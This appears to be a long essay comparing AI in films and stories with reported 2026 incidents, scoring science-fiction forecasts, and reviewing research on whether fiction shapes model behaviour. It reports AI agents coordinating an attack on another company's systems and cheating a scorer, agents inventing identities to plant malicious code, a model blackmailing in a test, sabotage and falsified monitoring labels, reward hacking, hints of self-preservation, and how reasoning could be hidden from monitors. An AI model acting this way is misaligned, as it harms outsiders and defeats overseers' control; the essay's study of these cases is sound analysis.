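| Motive | To get out, or to pass Nathan's test | A longer life | To learn how a test was scored | To solve a hacking challenge |
| Means | Conversation, sympathy, power cuts | Friendship with Sebastian, then force | Hacking, shared discoveries | Malicious code, false identities |
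| Target | Caleb, then Nathan | Tyrell | Another company's computers | A software maintainer and his project |
| Number | One, with Kyoko's help at the end | A small group | About 700 | Agents in 10 of 122 runs |
| Who set it up | Nathan | Tyrell | OpenAI | AISI, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI |

The agents at Hugging Face differed most from the replicants in *Blade Runner* in their motives. They too had a limited lifespan, because OpenAI gave each a fixed amount of computing to use on its task. Batty uses his last days to demand more life from his maker, but the agent that had set up the main message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more computing to use. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results might help the rest.

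Not all of the agents volunteered readily. One tried to put off such an experiment, and another pressed it to keep its promise because the information could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to go ahead. This is weak evidence that it preferred to keep running. It also couldn't complete its task without the budget, so it would have had a reason to keep it even without such a preference.

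*Ex Machina* is harder to distinguish from the real cases, because Nathan set Ava the task of escaping. Everything she does before he dies could be an attempt to pass a test, as the agents' actions were. Only her journey to the city, after the test is over, suggests that she wanted to be free.

A machine does not have to value freedom to resist control. A system that pursues only its task may still try to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off. Its attack on a company does the same damage whatever the motive. But a viewer who watches for resentment or longing would have had no warning of the attack on Hugging Face, or of the weapons in Dick's "Second Variety".

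The films also mislead viewers about how many AI agents may be involved. In Ex Machina, Nathan guards one machine and watches one visitor. At OpenAI, a single agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and agents divided the attack among themselves like departments of a firm. They did things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done. In the record, agents directed most of their pleading and moral pressure at other agents. When one agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to his data, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first gave up the idea.

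More generally, the films were right that capable systems can mislead people and can exceed limits that their makers thought secure. The AI in Hackenburg's experiments made false claims that its listeners seldom noticed, and the agents in AISI's tests invented people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing systems, and he called such events "significant loss of control".

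It is less clear how far that supports a fear that people will lose control of AI altogether, as The Indian Express points out. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for several days. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but by then most of the main organisers had stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

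### Who was responsible

OpenAI, like Nathan, had some warning. METR reports that on 4 July agents' activity caused a failure in an internal system they had been using to leave each other messages. OpenAI investigated the failure and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the following evening agents had set up the message board they used for the attack. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have responded earlier to the warning signs.

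Google, Meta and Anthropic traced their incidents to tests that somebody had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In Meta's case an outside testing firm had made the mistake, so it took some work to identify the company responsible. In reports published in the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic put much of the blame on small operational errors and on tasks that were too hard or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. These explanations support Bender and Calo's view that talk of rogue agents can hide what companies did.

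AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that it had also switched off some of the models' safeguards and had not told the agents what they must not do online. AISI was responsible for what it allowed, but the models still did something their makers would not have wanted, even if they broke no rule they had been given. A person who invented several identities to get harmful code into a stranger's project could hardly defend himself by saying that nobody had told him not to.

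The films make one owner responsible, whereas in the real cases several organisations share responsibility, and the harm fell mostly on outsiders such as Hugging Face. The makers' mistakes were ordinary, such as setting an impossible task or leaving a connection open.

### What would show a wish for freedom

A single well-documented case could change the conclusion about motive. Suppose an agent handed in a correct answer and then copied itself to a computer outside its makers' control. The copy would do nothing for the task, so the usual explanation would fail. The evidence would be stronger if agents did this after many unrelated tasks, without instructions to protect themselves or any hint of an imminent shutdown. A system that repeatedly gave up success at its task to keep running would also be hard to explain as anything but self-preservation.

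Researchers could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, then compare how often each group breaks its limits. If nearly all the violations came from agents with impossible tasks, that would support the explanation METR found at Hugging Face. Researchers could also tell half the agents that their run will end as soon as they submit an answer, and the rest that it will continue. If the agents are pursuing only the task, both groups should submit equally soon. The results would mean little if the agents recognised that they were being tested, as Apollo Research and OpenAI found models often do.

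It would help to know what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to establish, among other things, whether particular training had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. If OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for passing tests by any means, that would largely explain the attack on Hugging Face without supposing that they wanted freedom. Their motive would be less clear than it seems now if nothing in the training accounted for the attack.

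Most of the evidence about motive comes from agents' written reasoning. At Hugging Face, agents wrote openly about cheating, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. A system that wanted to be free and knew that people read its reasoning would have good reason not to mention that wish. As such systems become more capable, investigators will have to rely more on what the systems do after they finish a task.

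## How well science fiction has forecast AI

*Ex Machina* resembles the incidents of 2026 in some ways, but people chose the film for comparison after noticing the resemblance, so we can't use it to judge whether science fiction is a good guide to AI. A fair assessment would also include the films that nobody mentions any more.

### What scoring requires

To score a prediction, we need a claim made in advance, a date by which it should have come true, and an agreed way to check it. To score the person who made it, we also need a count of their misses. Fiction rarely provides all of this. One exception is Isaac Asimov's story "Everest", which predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain. Big Issue reports that the story appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top, and that Asimov said he had no gift for prediction.

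A high success rate may only mean that the predictions were easy. The software engineer Dan Luu graded several well-known forecasters and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, but noted that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made bad ones. For this reason, Arb Research also rated difficulty when it scored old predictions for Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes the scale, which ran from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend pointed to.

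### Lists of films that "predicted AI"

Articles about films that foresaw AI usually skip most of these steps. Mental Floss' *5 Chillingly Accurate Movies That Seemingly Foresaw the Rise of AI* names *Her*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Robot & Frank*, *Ex Machina* and *Minority Report*. *Her* belongs on the list because people do now have romantic relationships with chatbots. But *2001* got the date wrong, since by that year nobody had built a computer that could talk like HAL or sent a crew towards Jupiter. The entry on *Ex Machina* says the film raises questions about the rights and consciousness of AI, but doesn't identify anything in the plot that has since happened.

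Almost any remark can count as a successful prediction if people read it loosely enough. Luu describes how people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he said that a future accounting system would treat wealth as energy, and computers use energy to produce Bitcoin. The system Fuller described otherwise looks nothing like Bitcoin.

Even strict scoring would produce many hits by luck. Suppose that 500 novels and films make ten claims each, and that each claim has a 2 per cent chance of coming true by luck. The expected number of hits is 5,000 × 0.02, or 100. If the claims are independent, each work has a 0.98¹⁰ chance of having no hits, or about 82 per cent, so about 91 of the 500 works would have at least one. About eight would have two or more, which is enough to fill a list of five works that seem uncannily accurate.

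These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why a hundred successes aren't evidence of foresight until somebody counts all the claims. If a full count found 150 successes among the 5,000 claims, luck would be a poor explanation, because chance would seldom produce more than about 120. Mental Floss mentions only two failures, hoverboards and flying cars, and doesn't say which films they came from.

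### *Blade Runner* in November 2019

*Blade Runner* is easier to compare with what really existed than most films are, because an opening caption sets it in November 2019. The date may have been meant only to make Los Angeles look strange, so judging the film as a forecast is a little unfair to Ridley Scott.

| In the film | In November 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People live in off-world colonies | Six people were aboard the International Space Station, and nobody lived further away | Wrong |
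| A company manufactures biological workers who look human | Factories used robots, but none were biological or could pass for people | Wrong |
| Police fly cars between skyscrapers | Companies had prototypes, but no city had flying traffic | Wrong |
| Deckard searches a photograph by speaking to a machine, which seems to look round a corner | Phones obeyed spoken commands and software enlarged pictures, but it could not recover what a camera had never recorded | Partly right |
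| Deckard makes a video call from a public phone in a bar | Video calls were routine, though people made them on their own phones and computers | Right |

Arb leaves ambiguous cases out of its percentages, and by that rule *Blade Runner* gets one prediction out of four right. That prediction, video calling, was also an easy one for a 1982 film. AT&T had shown its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and started selling a video calling service in 1970, but the service had failed by the time the film came out.

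The score also depends on who picks the claims. An admirer of the film could raise it by adding the giant video advertisements, which many cities now have, and a critic could lower it by adding the illuminated sign for Pan Am, an airline that collapsed in 1991. Two of the five claims in the table, the replicants and the photograph machine, concern AI or something like it, and neither is a clear success. *Blade Runner 2049* and *Blade Runner 2099* can't be scored until the years in their titles.

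### *Ex Machina* and the search engine

Garland gave *Ex Machina* no date, so it cannot fail in the same way. But Nathan does explain how he built Ava, and we can compare his account with how companies later built real systems. He tells Caleb that his rivals thought search engines were a map of what people were thinking, when they actually showed how people think. He used BlueBook's search data as the basis of Ava's mind. To teach her facial expressions, he secretly turned on the cameras and microphones of the world's mobile phones. The phone makers found out but said nothing, because they were spying on their users too.

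The account of AI training in Ex Machina is fairly close to what happened. A large language model gets most of its humanlike ability from huge records of human behaviour that people produced for other reasons. Companies gathered much of this material without asking the authors. Google, which runs the leading search engine, is among the main developers. But developers began mainly with text from the web and books, which people had written for others to read, while Nathan used private searches and secret recordings.

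The idea was also in circulation when Garland wrote the script. "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", a 2009 essay by three Google researchers, argued that simple language programs with a lot of text often beat sophisticated ones with less. On Arb's scale the film's explanation probably deserves a 3 (speculative but on trend), or perhaps a 4.

The rest of Nathan's project looks much less like real AI development. He designs Ava's mind and body alone in his basement, whereas hundreds of people work on a leading model and train it in data centres the size of warehouses. There is only one Ava, but a company can run thousands of copies of its model at once. Nathan also hides Ava from everyone except Caleb, while OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web for anyone to try, and millions of people had opinions about it within weeks. Companies do keep secrets, but mostly about how they train their systems.

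### Talking before tidying

One of science fiction's biggest forecasting errors about AI was the order in which machines would learn to do things. Many stories have robots that can cook, clean and mind children, but few writers expected machines to produce fluent essays and passable paintings while no robot on sale could reliably tidy an ordinary kitchen.

Asimov's story "Robbie", in the version that opens *I, Robot* (1950), gets the order in which machines gained abilities almost exactly backwards. The story is set in the 1990s, when a family owns a robot nursemaid that can chase a little girl round the garden and rescue her from danger, but cannot speak. The only machine that talks is a museum exhibit too bulky to move, and it breaks down when the girl suggests that there are other robots like it. A chatbot can now answer a child's questions in any style she likes, but a robot that could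 play hide-and-seek with her would still be remarkable.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec explained why seeing and moving are harder to program than abstract reasoning. Evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Film-makers have another reason to misjudge which abilities are difficult for machines. An actor in a robot costume can already walk, pick up a cup and open a door, so a screenwriter never has to consider how hard these things are for a robot.

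Some earlier fiction did imagine machines that write. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), machines turn out cheap novels, and Roald Dahl published a story in 1953 about an engineer whose machine writes fiction and puts authors out of business. Dahl's story would score well as a forecast that machines would write, but Dahl didn't predict that they would do so before they could do housework. Readers in 1953 also had no obvious reason to trust Dahl over Asimov.

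### What three writers predicted outside their fiction

Science fiction writers also make predictions in their own names, and Arb scored many of these. Karnofsky wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right about it. He remembered that people called Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, so he asked Arb to look at them.

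Arb spent about eight weeks searching 475 files of essays, books and interviews, covering about a third of the three men's non-fiction. It took no predictions from their novels or stories. The table shows the share of predictions that came true, among those that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear result.

| | All predictions | Technology only | Rated 4 or 5 for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
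| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke said, also in 1964, that in perhaps fifty years someone could do business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he had expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and elsewhere that they would have conquered it. Since one of those two predictions had to come true, anyone scoring forecasts has to count the misses as well as the hits.

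Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is quite impressive, Clarke's is solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein's is bad. Overall, he calls the results "fine". He had reason to hope for that answer, because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. The results count against the critics' claim but don't show much more, since nobody knows what proportion of the predictions an ordinary well-read person would have got right.

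The percentages are also less reliable than they look. They leave out 69 ambiguous cases. If we counted those as misses, the rates would fall to 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb assigned each the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 of the predictions with a clear result were difficult, dated and purely about technology, and 11 of those came true.

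Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did slightly better than their easy ones, the opposite of what one would expect. This may be chance, or the people who rated difficulty decades later may have misjudged what seemed obvious at the time. The outcomes were also hard to judge. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as correct, then agreed to call it ambiguous after a reader objected.

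Luu reaches a much more negative conclusion about a different group, the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He graded those whose predictions were old and definite enough to grade. The best scored 10 per cent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent, but Luu got 7 per cent when he checked the list of predictions behind that claim. Karnofsky cites two other assessments of Kurzweil, in which his predictions for 2009 were judged true about as often as false, while his false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. A forecaster's score can evidently depend as much on who does the grading and which predictions are chosen as on the forecaster.

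Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply and learned from their past mistakes, while the poor ones applied a few big ideas to everything. Clarke's best-known success, forecasting communications satellites, fits this finding because he knew the subject well enough to publish a technical proposal for them in 1945. That success is not evidence that his novels are equally reliable about computers.

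A writer's fiction can differ greatly from what he expects to happen. Asimov, who wrote "Robbie", predicted in a 1964 article about 2014 that robots would exist by then but would be neither common nor very good. The forecast was sound, but nobody could have worked it out from his stories.

### A scenario written to be checked

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues combined fiction with forecasting. They told the story of an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, and gave it two endings. They filled the story with dates and figures because they found claims about the future frustratingly vague. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match humans in every area, though each thought it would probably take longer.

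In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the story's five authors, acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is still worth working through a detailed case, even an unlikely one. By the conjunction rule, a story with so many details was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but the details also let readers check where it was wrong and by how much.

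The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts after nine months. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the scenario. This figure measures speed, unlike Arb's success rate, and means that a development the story placed a year ahead would take about a year and a half.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. In the story, AI scored 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5 per cent, up from 72, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly more than the 18 billion predicted. In the story, the company OpenBrain led its rivals by three to nine months, but the authors judged that the leading American companies were really within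 two months of each other.

People should be wary when forecasters grade their own work. In this case, the forecasters chose an average that gave about 65 per cent over another that gave 75. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 in his own forecast. But the update also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly, so part of the rise may not reflect faster progress. The update reports other misses too. The story said China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but it had not, and a survey showed no growth in how much AI was on the public's mind, which the forecasters call their biggest error.

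In November one part of the scenario began to look too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace was plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if both figures are right, AI's contribution to its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders have no good way to check, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026).

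Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion using figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems can complete at least 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. METR and Naam are partly describing different companies, since METR studied Anthropic and Naam has little Anthropic data. They also measure different things, and AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks well even if it still fails at long ones.

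Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had greatly underestimated it. AI experts had also underestimated it, though by less, and Todd counts his own forecasts among the failures. The heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Sceptics therefore can't simply assume that people who write about AI exaggerate its progress.

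Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The blog belongs to Scott Alexander, one of his co-authors, but it does list some errors. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. His record is still far better than that of any film discussed here. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo is well known partly because his forecasts proved accurate. Karnofsky chose the Big Three to avoid this kind of selection.

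### What a forecaster can take from a story

Fiction can still help a forecaster by suggesting how one thing might cause another, or by raising a question to investigate. In Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", the police use three mutants who foresee crimes. A police chief reads a prediction that he will commit murder, and his decisions change because he has read it. The lack of psychics in real police forces is a poor reason to dismiss the story, because predictions that change what people do are a real problem in policing, as in Hermann's example of American police software.

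The question still needs a date and a probability, which have to come from outside the film. Suppose a forecaster watches Nathan explain how he tapped the world's phones and wonders whether a real company might do the same. She could turn this into a claim that by the end of 2030 a European or American regulator will fine a company for training an AI system on secret phone recordings. To estimate the probability, she could count past fines for similar offences and find out how much companies need recordings of ordinary speech. Nathan's success should hardly change her estimate, because Garland could write the plan as successful whether or not it would work in reality.

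## Whether fiction shapes AI systems, their makers and their regulators

A forecaster can discount Nathan's success in *Ex Machina* because Garland invented it. But she would have to take the film more seriously if it helped cause the future she is forecasting, whether because engineers copied it, a politician wrote a rule in response to it, or an AI system learned from the script how an AI behaves. Fiction's influence on AI systems is easier to test than its influence on politicians. Researchers can train two systems on different text and compare them, but they can't compare Ronald Reagan's presidency with one in which he never saw *WarGames*.

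### How a model might learn the villain's part

A company first trains a large language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The collection includes film scripts, plot summaries and fan fiction, as well as news and research about dangerous AI. A model predicts such text better if it picks up how each kind of character tends to act. For example, when the crew in a story decides to disconnect the ship's computer, the computer is more likely to resist than to accept the decision.

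In the second stage, post-training, the company trains the model to play one character, a helpful AI assistant. This training can't cover every situation. If it included nothing like Anthropic's blackmail test, in which Claude ran an invented firm's email, the model may continue the way stories that open like that usually do. Because it can send emails, it can act out the story as it writes it.

Researchers call this result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the makers intended. It can happen even if the model doesn't want anything or mistake its situation for a film. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, set out the idea in a March 2025 essay. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him describing it as still "pretty hypothetical".

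### The same model with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on text that differed only in what it contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, far fewer than the leading models have. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most text about AI, including passages about villains such as HAL 9000. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

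The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the main set of questions. The last column shows the results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

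| Text used in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. The invented documents covered the same situations as these questions, so the models could have been repeating what they had read. But good examples also cut bad choices from 40 per cent to 6 per cent on 1,503 questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. Bad examples made no difference on those questions.

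The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent could be partly due to more guessing. But when the researchers added the bad examples only at the very end of pretraining, the models chose the bad action 74 per cent of the time, which guessing can't explain. After post-training, they still chose it 43 per cent of the time.

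The 21 per cent in the table also fits the theory poorly, because a model trained on extra material about bad AI ended up behaving better than one trained without it. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a kind of behaviour more easily when it appears often in the model's training data. If they are right, removing every story about hostile AI from that data could make some models behave worse.

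None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fiction. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data, including ordinary discussion of AI, and the invented documents included research papers, news reports and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film plots. A model could have learned to associate AI with bad behaviour from safety researchers' warnings alone.

In one smaller experiment, Tice and colleagues used only fiction. They added a kind AI to out-of-copyright novels, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a cheerful and loyal artificial companion. They also tried nearly 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being with a special name. Both sets helped much less than the plain documents. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other people, and that a small model may not connect Huck's companion with a decision about its own successor.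 They didn't test stories about hostile AI separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether a film like *Ex Machina* does harm.

### What Anthropic says about the blackmail

Anthropic has made the best-known claim that fiction affected a leading model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) sets out three explanations that the company's researchers considered for Claude's blackmail at the invented firm Summit Bridge. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded blackmail. Training in other skills might have done the same. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

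The researchers chose the third. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the blackmail test the model used tools such as email. They also found that Claude misbehaved much more in a similar test when they gave the AI in the scenario another name. This suggests that safety training had improved a character called Claude more than AI characters in general.

The researchers also put a smaller model through a reduced version of post-training, and its misbehaviour fell slightly. If the safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the misbehaviour should have risen. This is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the reduced version focused on safety and would not show what effect training in coding or other skills might have.

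Even if Claude did fall back on pretraining, that wouldn't show which part of it was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from the training text.

Anthropic's researchers added more fiction to Claude's training. They had a model write stories about AIs that behave admirably, many of them about everyday events such as a difficult conversation with a user. The stories described the character's reasoning and feelings, including how it set boundaries and coped with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of them to other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a large set of documents about Claude's principles, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 per cent to 19.

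This is good evidence that fiction can change how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that fiction caused the original problem. Claude also improved when it was trained without stories, on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. These conversations worked about as well as a set of examples 28 times larger that closely imitated the test.

Anthropic's success with stories seems to conflict with the failure of Huck's companion. Anthropic used larger models and wrote its stories to explain good decisions, and either difference might account for the result. Its researchers say they don't know what makes such a story work.

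News reports made the claim narrower and more certain. The headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* mentions only fiction, but the article quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would also include essays and news. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, names "fictional stories online" as the cause.

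The Next Web (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether an AI was only playing an evil AI, since the result and the harm are the same. That is true for the person receiving the threat, but the distinction matters to the engineer who has to decide whether to change the training text, the safety training or the rewards.

### Learning from human characters

Models can also pick up habits from stories with no AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help became insulting, and the helper responded with friendly advice that was subtly harmful. When the model then advised users on unrelated subjects, it gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with users who stayed polite.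 Without those 100 stories, the figure for rude users was below 1 per cent.

A second experiment used two kinds of helper characters, helpful and dismissive. When somebody told them not to do something, the helpful ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. In later conversations, the assistant copied the helpful characters about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive ones about 10 per cent. When the researchers told the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. The assistant had learned both habits, and which one it showed depended on the role it was playing.

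The resemblance that matters can be subtle. In another version, the helpers differed only in whether they owned items such as a mug or sweatshirt from a famous university. The assistant copied helpers who owned such items 50 per cent of the time and the others 22 per cent of the time.

If this holds for ordinary fiction, an openly murderous robot may influence an assistant less than a courteous human adviser who gives bad advice out of spite. Ava is harder to place because she is an AI and pleasant to talk to, like an assistant, but betrays the person she talks to. *Story Imprinting* has no AI characters, so it doesn't show which of these traits would matter more. Its stories were also the only text in a short final stage of training, whereas the script of *Ex Machina* is a tiny part of a model's pretraining text.

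### Misbehaviour that needs no stories

Training a system to reach a goal can produce misbehaviour even when the system has not been trained on any text. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. Poker programs have learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves.

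The assistant's goals could also explain much of what happened at Summit Bridge, since it can't finish its task after a shutdown. It would still have to know that a man having an affair might give in to a threat, but it could learn that from newspapers and court reports. On this explanation, films add little except perhaps the expectation that an AI makes threats.

Associations learned from text can also determine how far misbehaviour that began with rewards spreads. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which had learned to cheat for rewards began to misbehave in other ways. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but not when it was carrying out tasks. The wider misbehaviour disappeared once the researchers used extra documents to break the model's learned association between cheating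 and being bad.

Researchers could separate the two causes by training four models, two on ordinary text and two on the same text with fiction about AI removed. They would then reward one model in each pair for cheating. If stories are the main cause, the models trained without them should blackmail less, whether or not they were rewarded for cheating. If rewards are the main cause, the two models rewarded for cheating should misbehave about equally. The filter would have to be thorough, because a model can learn about *The Terminator* from a news article, much as one of the students in Budapest knew the film without having seen it.

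Other kinds of misbehavior have persisted since the blackmail was fixed. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Machines in well-known films don't usually help an employer commit fraud, so the films seem a less natural explanation for that behavior than for blackmail.

### Films that developers say they copied

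Developers often say that a film inspired them, and they often say it when they have something to sell. A private decision made before a launch is better evidence of influence than a remark made on launch day. The evidence is also stronger if the product has a feature that its makers would probably not have chosen without the film.

Amazon's voice assistant does fairly well by this standard. Its executives have said they were trying to build the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers anyone who speaks to it from anywhere in the room. Apple had put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, but Amazon's Echo, which went on sale in 2014, was a speaker with no screen that could hear people across a kitchen. That was difficult to build, and the television series gave the engineers a clear target. Amazon might still have built something similar without the series, since it didn't make a popular phone and had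 good reason to put its assistant somewhere else.

The most famous case is OpenAI's use of *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film, in which Scarlett Johansson voices the AI. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that talked, laughed and responded to a user's tone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted one word, "her". A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system, that she had refused, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. She thought one of the voices, Sky, sounded very like her own. OpenAI stopped using Sky, but said that the voice belonged to another actress and that it had never meant it to resemble Johansson's.

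Altman's post was publicity, and by itself would show only that he expected people to know the film. The private approach to Johansson eight months earlier is much better evidence that *Her* affected how he wanted the product to sound. It doesn't show that OpenAI built a talking assistant because of the film, since companies had been working on spoken conversation for decades and Siri came out two years before *Her*. Any effect the film had was probably on the voice and manner of the assistant, which may matter most in whether users become attached to it.

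Elon Musk has used films both as warnings and as advertising. In a 2014 television interview, he said he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology, and mentioned *The Terminator*. He helped found OpenAI the following year. But within weeks of the interview he was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a nonfiction book that argues at length that AI is worth worrying about. He may have named the film because television viewers would recognise it.

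Musk has mostly used *Blade Runner* for advertising. In November 2019, the month in which the film is set, he unveiled Tesla's Cybertruck in Los Angeles and compared it to something from the film. When he presented a driverless taxi in 2024, he showed a picture of a man in a long coat looking at a ruined city, and said that he loved *Blade Runner* but wasn't sure we wanted that future. Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049*, sued, alleging that Tesla had shown an imitation of an image from that film after Alcon refused permission to use the original. The first film may have influenced the truck's angular look, but nothing in the taxi presentation suggests that it influenced how the car drives.

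### Two presidents at Camp David

*WarGames* (1983) is about a teenager who breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war, because the computer doesn't distinguish a game from a real war. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes in *Dark Territory* (2016) how the film affected President Reagan, who watched it at Camp David the weekend it opened. A few days later Reagan described the plot to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether something like that could happen. About a week later Vessey told him the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months afterwards Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

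This is the best of the policy anecdotes, because each step led to the next and people other than the film's publicists witnessed it. It still doesn't show that the directive depended on the film. Computer experts had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s. One of them, Willis Ware, had advised the screenwriters, so the film partly served to pass an existing warning to the president. The film probably brought the review forward, but nobody can say by how long.

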